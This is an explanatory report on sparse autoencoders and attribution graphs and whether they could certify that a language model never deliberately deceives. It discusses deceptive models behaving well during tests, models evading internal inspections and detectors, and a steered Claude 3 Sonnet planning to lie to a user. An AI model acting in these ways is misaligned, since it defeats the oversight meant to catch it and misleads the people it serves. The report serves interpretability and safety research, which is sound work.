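# Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs judged against a certification standard

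## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are methods for reading what a trained language model represents and computes. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the numbers inside a model into a short list of components, many of which people can name. An attribution graph traces, for one piece of text, how such components influenced one another and the model's output. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers extended these methods from a single-layer toy model to commercial systems. Some also hoped that a developer who could read a model's internals completely might be able to certify that it will never deliberately deceive anyone.

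### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (setting negative ones to zero, for example), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector of the original length.

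Both steps add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as a pair of equations, which without the indices come to:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers added to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. An *activation* is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token. It may come from the residual stream or from the neurons inside an MLP.

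Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. An observer who sees one fire learns very little about what the model has picked up from the text.

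### Five features in two dimensions

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents internally, such as the text being in Arabic script or the code containing a bug. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It is less clear what exactly should count as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit to any of them.

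A space of *m* dimensions can hold only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles, and their number grows quickly with *m*. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This causes interference, because a feature that is present also registers faintly along the directions that overlap with its own.

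Elhage and colleagues showed superposition arising in networks small enough to analyse completely. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, then reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a set of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x′. When there are five features and two dimensions, and the features are present most of the time, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is present only 5% of the time and all are equally important, it represents all five, with directions 72° apart in a regular pentagon.

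When the directions have length 1, a feature at full strength interferes with the reading for any other feature by adding the cosine of the angle between their directions: cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the two beyond. ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the true one. A negative bias can remove the 0.31 readings as well, but it also lowers the true reading, so the directions have to be slightly longer to compensate. Lengthening them to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 cancels all the interference from one full-strength feature.

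| Feature (angle) | Raw reading, only feature 1 present | After bias and ReLU | Raw reading, features 1 and 3 present | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0°) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 (72°) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 3 (144°) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 (216°) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 (288°) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The right-hand half of the table shows what can go wrong when features occur together. The directions of features 1 and 3 largely cancel, and the network reads off feature 2, which is absent. But if each feature occurs 5% of the time, two or more of the five coincide only about 2% of the time. Exactly one occurs about 20% of the time, and otherwise none do. These rare errors do less harm than permanently discarding three features, so superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse.

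Elhage and colleagues saw trained networks shift the bias and lengthen the directions in this way, though they call the bias slight. (With the full cancellation in the table, a feature at strength 0.5 is reconstructed as 0.28.) They also thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and its features differ in importance and tend to occur together.

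Bricken and colleagues tried to build a model without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly on A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Language-model training favors the lower loss, and therefore the polysemantic neuron. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and separate the features in its activations afterwards.

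### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small separate network for doing the untangling. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each *latent*, and a well-trained encoder leaves almost all of the entries at zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are biases, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each column dᵢ of D is the direction for latent i, so in the second equation x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions. The full set of latents is the *dictionary*. The researcher chooses its size, which affects how finely the latents divide up concepts. Many papers also call the latents "features", but it is safer to use separate terms, since a latent stands for a feature only if the training has worked as hoped.

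Training adjusts all four sets of numbers, over a very large sample of activations, to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the squared size of the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which sums the latents' values, and the constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The formula assumes that every direction dᵢ has length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the directions to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each fᵢ in the penalty by the length of its direction. The loss does not measure whether the components are understandable. Researchers hope that sparse components will be, and check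 after training.

A small case makes the trade-off visible. Let the activation be x = (1.2, 1.6), and let a dictionary of three latents have the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). With three directions in two dimensions there are endless ways to write x. Twice d₃ gives it exactly, and so does 1.2 d₁ + 1.6 d₂. Suppose the rows of the encoder are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases −0.5, −0.5 and −0.05, and the decoder's bias is zero. The encoder then computes:

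- latent 1: 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.9, which ReLU turns into 0
- latent 2: −1.2 + 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0
- latent 3: 0.72 + 1.28 − 0.05 = 1.95

The decoder returns 1.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.17, 1.56). The reconstruction error is (0.03, 0.04), with a squared size of 0.0025. At λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975. Using latents 1 and 2 instead would rebuild x perfectly, but the larger penalty would raise the loss to 0.28.

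The L1 penalty also pulls every latent's value towards zero, because it penalises the size of the value as well as the latent's being active. Setting latent 3 to its correct value of 2 therefore raises the loss slightly, to 0.2, even though it removes the error altogether. Most later designs are meant to avoid this shrinkage.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues drop the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024). Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, and the training loss is just the reconstruction error. In the example, without biases, the encoder's raw scores are −0.4, 0.4 and 2. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only latent 3, at its full value of 2, and the reconstruction is exact. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly, and it is the same for every token.

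JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged. With the same raw scores as before, plain ReLU would leave latent 2 active at 0.4, a false alarm. A bias of −0.5 removes the false alarm, but also takes 0.5 off latent 2 when it should be active. A threshold of 0.5 removes the false alarm without subtracting anything. The penalty also changes, with λ now multiplying the number of active latents (the L0 count), whatever their values. A tiny shift in a threshold almost never changes the loss on a given activation, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the slope of the average loss from the scores very close to the threshold.

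Dead latents, which stop firing during training and then contribute nothing, are a problem for all these designs. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues add a second loss term that trains the dead latents to model the reconstruction error.

Some other algorithms for finding sparse descriptions are more powerful than sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler method because it can handle billions of activations and because its encoder resembles an MLP layer. A stronger method might find structure in the activations that the model itself cannot use.

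### Labels, steering and probes

The directions in a finished dictionary are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE, records where the corresponding latent fires, and reads the passages where it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues display the top 20 passages for each latent. Nearly all the passages for one latent mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it after the bridge.

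A label based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly may not fit its weaker activations, which are more numerous. Bricken and colleagues checked this for a latent they had labelled "Arabic script", a concept that a computer can easily recognise from character codes. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. These shares measure specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity, or how often the latent fires when the concept is present, is much harder to measure for abstract concepts because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge.

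Nobody can read passages for millions of latents, so language models now do most of the labelling. The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They showed GPT-4 text on which a neuron fired and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where a label covering every "stop" gets a good score.

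Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough to apply to whole dictionaries, at about $200 per million latents. Their explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label. A scoring model then uses the label to pick out which of a mixed set of new excerpts activate the latent. In a second test, the new excerpts have tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. It is important to include excerpts on which the latent does not fire, since most text does not activate any given latent. The choice of excerpts for the explainer also matters. Using only those with the strongest activations tends to produce a specific label that misses weaker ones, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce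 a label too vague to be useful.

Researchers intervene on a latent to test whether the model uses its direction, which is a separate question from what makes the latent fire. They run the model up to the SAE's layer, change one latent's value, and then run the remaining layers. Changing latent i from fᵢ to v adds (v − fᵢ) × dᵢ to the activation. In the worked example, setting latent 3 to zero would subtract (1.17, 1.56) and leave (0.03, 0.04), the part that the dictionary did not reconstruct. Setting a latent to zero is called ablation, and holding it at a chosen high or low value to change what the model writes is called *steering*.

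When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They also steered a latent that fires on errors in computer code. Raising it made the model produce an error message for a correct program, and lowering it far below zero made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Tests like these provide some evidence about whether a label is right, because the SAE is trained only on the activations at its own layer and not on how its latents affect the output. Some latents are easier to label by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that activates on text with no simple pattern but makes the model write words related to reputation.

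A *linear probe* is an older and simpler tool for detecting one chosen concept in a model's activations. A researcher collects activations, labels each according to whether the concept is present, and fits a classifier of the form p = σ(w · x + b), where x is the activation, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The vector w is then a direction for that concept. A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and returns a whole dictionary at once, including latents for things nobody had in mind. Probes can also be used to test an SAE. Gao and colleagues fitted probes on single latents instead of the whole activation, using 61 yes-or-no tasks, to find out whether a dictionary had a latent for concepts they expected the model to represent.

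### From one layer to production models

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published their SAEs for a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 4 October 2023. Templeton and colleagues followed on 21 May 2024 with SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. In June 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues published a study of transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP's output from its input and so imitate a step of the computation. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic released *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which built attribution graphs out of transcoder latents. The same month Google DeepMind, whose researchers had developed the JumpReLU design, decided to deprioritise SAE research.

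## What certifying a model from its internals would require

Certifying a model means making a justified claim, based on its internals, that no input will cause it to deliberately do a specified kind of harm. Safety testing cannot support a claim this strong. The claim covers only deliberate harm, so a certificate against deception would not rule out the model giving a wrong drug dose by mistake. A justified claim can still be uncertain. A developer might be 95% confident that the claim is true, which is very different from claiming that the model behaves well on 95% of inputs.

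Behavioural tests support only claims about failure rates. If a model passes n tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A million clean tests would put the rate below about three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A model that starts to deceive people only after reading about some future event will pass every test run before that event. Testers also cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens.

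Interpretability can also serve humbler purposes, and it is easy to mistake success at one of them for progress towards a certificate.

| Activity | Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | This model has a problem of this kind | One confirmed example |
| Monitoring | Nothing is wrong on the input the model is handling now | A check that runs on each input, fast enough to act on |
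| Arguing that risk is acceptable | Serious harm is unlikely, given the model, its safeguards and its use | Estimates of how often each safeguard fails |
| Certification | No input will lead to the stated harm | An account of the model that covers every input |

A search that finds no faults is informative only if it was likely to find any that existed. A monitor can be useful on an untrusted model because somebody can stop the model when the alarm sounds. A safety case, the engineering term for an argument about risk, may even assume that the model is hostile and rely on strict limits to what it can reach. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) divides the available tools into "behavioral science", which covers what an AI does, and "transparency tools", which cover its internal cognition. The essay rates serious work on behaviour highly, particularly once AI systems can do much of the labour.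 A safety case can use both kinds of tool, but a certificate must rest on transparency tools.

### The case for asking so much

The demand comes from a view of how advanced AI could go wrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, now publishes an edited version.

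Yudkowsky expects that once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to do so within about two years, and some of them will be careless. A safe but weak system would not stop them. He argues that somebody therefore has to use a powerful AI for a *pivotal act*, an action strong enough to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. His usual example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this, and uses it only to indicate how much power the task would take. An AI with that much power could also kill everyone. Its developers cannot rehearse the act at full strength, because a failed rehearsal would leave nobody to learn from it, so the AI has to be safe on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try".

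Before that attempt, the developers could base their confidence on the AI's plan, its record, or an understanding of how it thinks. Yudkowsky rejects reviewing the plan, because the plan is worth having only if it draws on things people do not know. A DNA sequence for an unfamiliar molecular machine might have the promised effect and another one as well, and no biologist could tell from the sequence. A realistic plan would also leave decisions for later ("build a laboratory, run experiments, then choose a design"), so a reviewer who approves it is trusting choices the AI has not yet made.

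A good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can build one up only on tasks where failure is survivable, and none of those tasks closely resembles a pivotal act such as seizing every GPU. An AI clever enough for the real task is also probably clever enough to tell it from practice. If it has aims that its developers would not like, it has every reason to behave well during practice, where misbehaving would gain it little and prompt them to retrain it. If it is patient enough to do so, its record will be identical to that of a well-meaning AI.

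Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that good behaviour can fail to carry over to new conditions. Natural selection shaped people very strictly for leaving descendants, and their behaviour more or less served that end until they invented contraception. He gives this example great weight because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. But it is one case, and training a neural network differs from evolution in many ways, so it is a reason to worry about the same failure in models but weaker support for predicting it.

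If neither plans nor records can justify confidence in an AI, the only source left is understanding how it thinks, so the argument about strategy becomes a requirement for interpretability to meet. Yudkowsky disclaims "provable" alignment and would settle for a less than 50% chance that the AI kills more than a billion people, so the requirement is weaker than mathematical proof. But even modest confidence has to apply to a situation unlike any in the tests, and the failure rate in the tests doesn't establish the failure rate there. The evidence therefore has to hold on inputs nobody has tried.

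### Detection, repair and selection

Yudkowsky had little hope that interpretability would deliver such evidence. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from September 2021, he predicted that Chris Olah, who led much of the early work in the field, would get "far too little done far too late", though he also called Olah exceptional for working on a path to anything important at all. He expected that when people needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them, the field would be offering attention patterns from layer 47. The tools have since advanced well beyond attention patterns, and researchers can now name and steer latents. Determining whether a model is plotting is much harder, because it concerns everything the model might be doing.

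*AGI Ruin* adds that a developer whose tools catch a medium-strength AI planning murder still does not know how to build a strong one that isn't planning murder, and that a less careful rival may run a similar system two years later. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, sees more use in detecting such a problem. His *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) argues that developers who can watch a model's internal structure change during training have a feedback loop, and so need not get the structure right on the first attempt. This answers Yudkowsky's first point for a developer who is willing to stop and try again, but not his point about the rival.

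Yudkowsky points out that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts pushes it partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad ones that the detector misses. As a toy example, suppose a detector flags a fault in a model, and the developer retrains the model until the detector no longer flags it. Each round of retraining has a 9% chance of removing the fault and a 1% chance of hiding it from the detector, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the final model still has the fault is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. If removal and hiding are equally likely, the chance is 50%. Neither result depends on how accurate the detector is on models that weren't trained against it.

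Discarding a flagged model and training a new one from scratch is safer than training against the detector, because the detector then filters models without shaping them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger's account of what Olah believed at the time, calls this a "mulligan", after the free second shot in golf. It depends on the model not trying to deceive the tools. Even then, the result depends on how common bad models are. Suppose a detector misses 5% of bad models and never flags a good one. About 5% of the models that pass are bad if half of all training runs produce a bad model, but 83% are bad if 99% of runs do. Some of the disagreement about how good a detector has to be is about this base rate. Yudkowsky thinks that almost every attempt on the current path would end badly, and on that assumption even an accurate detector is close to useless.

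The 2021 conversation also raised the more basic question of what a certificate would certify. Steve Omohundro, who sees mathematical proof as the most powerful way to constrain intelligent systems, proposed never deploying a system without proven limits on its behaviour. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be, since a proof about rounding errors in a huge table of numbers has nothing to do with what the system is trying to achieve in the world. Omohundro replied that people can state some limits formally, such as that a robot butler must stay on the premises, if they have a formal representation of its location. Yudkowsky answered that the representations a machine learns for itself are unlabelled and will not exactly match human concepts or reality. Naming features and tracing circuits is one way to try to supply the missing labels.

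### From every input to every feature

Interpretability researchers had meanwhile set themselves a similarly strong standard. Elhage and colleagues wanted confidence that a model would never do things like "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and wrote that it was unclear how anyone might show this. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gave "a model will never lie" as an example of the claims that safety calls for. He noted that such claims are foreign to machine learning, which normally deals in averages over a known range of inputs. A claim that a model will never do something must hold even in the worst case and for inputs outside that range. Olah thought the task might be slightly easier because perhaps only deliberate failures need to count, but he added that it was very unclear how to capture those. He called the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

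The idea, which became known as *enumerative safety*, is to check a model's features instead of its prompts. Nobody can go through 10^500 prompts, but people with good software could go through a dictionary of ten million latents. If everything the model computes passes through its features, then a statement that holds for every feature and every connection between features also holds for every prompt. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of the network's computation. Superposition is the main obstacle, because without it the list of neurons could serve as the list of features. SAEs are an attempt to recover the list of features from a trained model.

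Hubinger draws a related distinction between best-case transparency, which means explaining one chosen part of a model ("what does this attention head do?"), and worst-case transparency, which means answering a question about the whole model ("does anything in it do this?"). Researchers can become very good at explaining chosen parts and still be unable to answer questions about the whole. Hubinger's tree has eight levels of difficulty, from best-case inspection of a finished model to a worst-case method that works on models trying to evade it and keeps working when developers train against its results.

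Hubinger places the turning point at the sixth level and does not think success requires the eighth. At the sixth, developers can reliably train for worst-case properties as long as the model has not yet become deceptive. They could then try to keep the model from acquiring something that deception depends on, such as planning far ahead, and would never have to detect the deception itself. The method fails if a model can deceive without that precursor. Hubinger's example is a short-sighted model that could cooperate with future versions of itself and end up acting like a far-sighted one.

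Even a complete list of a model's features with no suspicious entry would not be enough to certify the model. Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote that showing there is no "deceptive behavior" feature is not quite what they want, because they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent bad conduct too. A model with no concept of deception could not follow the plot of *Othello*, spot a fraudulent invoice or understand an instruction not to lie. If a model's dictionary had no latent for deception, the most likely explanation would be that the dictionary had missed it. Elhage and colleagues suggest a subtler kind of claim, that none of the deception features take part in circuits X, Y and Z.

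A circuit is a set of features together with the connections through which they influence one another and the output. When a model answers a customer's question about a faulty product, its deception features might be active harmlessly because the customer says that another shop cheated her, and they might help the model understand why she is suspicious. A certificate would have to rule out a circuit in which the model represents the product's fault, represents an advantage in her not knowing about it, and therefore chooses words that mislead her. Many of the same features could be active in both cases, with different connections between them and the output, so a certificate would need both a dictionary, which supplies the features, and an attribution graph, which supplies connections.

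### Five premises

The argument for a certificate needs five premises. The division into five is this report's own analysis and does not come from any of the works above.

1. Complete coverage: the dictionary includes every feature that could play a part in the harm.
2. Well-defined units: the latents correspond to parts that the model itself uses, so that "all features" has a definite meaning.
3. Faithful circuits: the connections that researchers trace are the steps by which the model really reaches its output.
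4. Validity for all inputs: what researchers learn about those connections holds for every prompt, including those they never studied.
5. Reliability under selection: the other premises hold even if training, or the model's own efforts, may have selected the model to pass.

If all five premises are true, and somebody has defined the harm as a type of circuit, then researchers can search all the connections for it. Finding no such circuit would mean that no input can activate one. If any premise is false, the conclusion does not follow. If each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That might satisfy Yudkowsky, but most people would want more confidence than that before boarding an aircraft.

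Coverage is a demanding requirement because a harmful plan may use very little of the model. A disposition to behave well until a certain date might involve a handful of features out of millions. A dictionary that captures 99% of what a model represents could miss exactly those features, so no percentage short of 100 is obviously enough. Hubinger adds that deception could be in the parts that researchers cannot read, or in the interactions between parts that they can. If the explained part of a model performs well enough by itself, developers could deal with the unreadable parts by discarding them and running only the rest. The resulting model would be less capable. Developers would also have to be sure that the exact values of the latents carried no information beyond what the labels suggest, and that many individually sensible parts could not combine to do harm.

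A claim about "all deception features" requires well-defined units. One dictionary might have a single latent for deception, while another splits the same content into forty narrow ones, with separate latents for white lies and for bluffing at poker. Researchers would need some reason to think that either list matches the model's own divisions. A probe can also find a plausible unit where the model has none. In Olah's example from image recognition, a linear probe on a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes will find a "dog head" direction, although the network does not assemble its dog-head detector until later. The units could also be real but unfamiliar to people. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be utterly alien. According to Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah had found that better image models tend to have clearer concepts, and expected this to continue up to roughly human-level ability,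 after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly strange.

A wrong account of a model's steps can still predict its outputs on every test. Two programs might both give the right answer for every multiplication up to 12 × 12, one by calculating and the other by looking the answer up in a table, but they would differ at 13 × 13. A certificate based on the wrong account would fail on the untested inputs it was meant to cover. Olah hoped to find a reliable foundation in small circuits, where statements about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. He acknowledged that such statements are much narrower than claims about a whole model, and that a great many of them would have to be assembled. In the 2019 account, he pictured the end result as a translation of the entire network into readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of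 lines.

Each attribution graph describes one prompt, so even a large set of perfectly faithful graphs covers only the prompts it was built from. Elhage and colleagues saw a version of this difficulty in their toy models, where features that tend to occur together often sit at right angles to one another. This suggests a way to understand a model within a narrow range of inputs, but they doubted that it would be enough, because useful statements about safety need accounts that hold across the full distribution of inputs and beyond it. To certify a model from such graphs, researchers would have to derive the connections from the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt, or show that the prompts they have not examined cannot produce anything new.

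The premise about selection has to hold against both gradient descent and a deceptive model. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, will exploit flaws in the tools if developers train against their results. Hubinger thinks a deceptive model is the harder adversary, even though gradient descent has direct access to the weights and far more computing power. Gradient descent takes small, local steps that people might learn to follow, whereas a deceptive model can plan. Even without knowing how the tools work, it could adopt a policy of rarely thinking about deception, or of behaving well until something very strange happens and only then reconsidering. Hubinger compares this to a person learning to beat a lie detector. He notes that researchers can see much more of a network than of a brain, but that a model may have more control over its own thinking than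 a person has.

If a method is reliable only for models that are not trying to evade it, a developer cannot tell whether a clean result came from an honest model or from a deceptive one that evaded the method. Using AI to inspect the millions of latents raises another doubt, because people would be trusting one AI to assess another. Olah thought there were surely clever ways around this, but that many of them would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

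### Lower standards

By 2019 some safety researchers were already replying that nobody should expect transparency tools to prove an AI safe. They expected AI to improve gradually, with small failures before large ones. In that case, developers should be able to make their systems highly reliable, though not perfect, through the ordinary engineering practice of inspecting them, attacking them and fixing the faults they find. These researchers would accept tools that let people notice a fault in time, on the explicit condition that people can recover from the first serious failure. Yudkowsky rejects that condition. This dispute is about how AI will develop, so no result about SAEs can settle it. Others doubted that noticing faults would be enough even if progress were gradual, because competition can keep companies deploying systems they know are flawed.

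Some interpretability researchers think that no method in sight, whether it examines behaviour or internals, will give high reliability on systems far more intelligent than people. They consider it inconsistent to reject behavioural tests because a clever model could pass them, but overlook how it could also pass an inspection of its internals. They propose several layers of defence instead. Linear probes, which take little compute, would run on every conversation and flag suspicious ones for slower checks, and researchers would use steering during tests to hide from a model that it was being tested.

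Combining checks helps to the extent that they fail on different occasions. If one check misses 20% of bad actions and another misses 30%, together they miss 6% if the misses are independent, but 20% if everything that gets past the better check also gets past the worse one. A model that looks for gaps the checks share makes the 20% figure more likely. But the first AI systems able to do great damage should be much easier to catch than a superintelligence, and a check that works on those systems would be worth having even if it later stopped working.

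In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for less than a certificate. He says the company's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would eventually like a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI scanner, to diagnose, treat and scan again. As evidence of progress, he cites an exercise in which teams had to find a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

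A scan that finds "most" problems, say 90%, is less useful if it misses the ones a model conceals than if it misses 10% at random, because concealed problems are the reason people wanted a scan. Repeated scanning and treatment could also turn into the retraining loop described earlier, unless developers keep some of their tools out of the treatment. Amodei accepts an imperfect scan partly because he thinks time is short. He expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He bet strongly on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, which was slower than the company's goal.

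Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than the vague, approximate kind. He reasons that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. In a discussion of Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise SAE research, he disputed part of the company's evidence but agreed that people who had valued SAEs as a stepping stone to enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed, though he had never been one of them.

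Marks puts perhaps 35% of the expected value of interpretability in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in using it to oversee a kind of thinking that developers already worry about but cannot isolate with data. For example, a model that answers questions correctly in training might be reporting what it believes or what it thinks the questioner believes. Both give the same answer when the questioner is right, so more examples of that kind will not separate them, but inspecting the latents behind the answer might. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up in practice, given how much effort developers could put into collecting better data. If Marks is right that it will, a dictionary only needs to contain the latents that distinguish the two possibilities, even if it misses others.

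## How much of a model a feature dictionary captures

It is hard to check whether a dictionary includes every feature that could matter, because nobody has a complete list of a model's features. Researchers rely on three indirect measures. *Variance explained* is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the dictionary rebuilds. *Behaviour preserved* is how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. *Concepts found* is the share of the concepts a model evidently represents that have a latent in the dictionary. All three measure coverage, but a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

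### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024 the best results with SAEs came from small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream at a single point halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute. It also collects features that the model builds over several layers, but a dictionary trained at the midpoint cannot properly capture a feature that later layers help to supply.

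In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The larger dictionaries had many dead latents, which Templeton and colleagues defined as latents that did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents trained | Dead | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
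| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many working ones. A few of the "dead" latents may have represented very rare concepts. If a concept appears once in 12 million tokens, its latent has a fair chance of not activating over 10 million tokens.

Many of the working latents were abstract. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about inputs unlike the SAE's training data.

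The code-error latent fires when a programmer misspells a variable as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not when the same misspelling appears in English directions to turn right. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, so it detects more than typos. Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another function that adds. When Templeton and colleagues switched this latent on for a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

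These cases are hand-picked, but the latents also did better in random samples. When Claude 3 Opus labelled 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, the latents' labels predicted activations on new text significantly better. For 82% of the latents tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the SAE had not simply reproduced the model's neurons.

### Latents for deception and power-seeking

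Templeton and colleagues also found latents for manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time while hiding strength, self-improving AI, flattery and biological weapons. Steering changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the labels. When they held a latent for secrecy at five times its highest observed value, the model used its reasoning scratchpad to plan to lie to the user.

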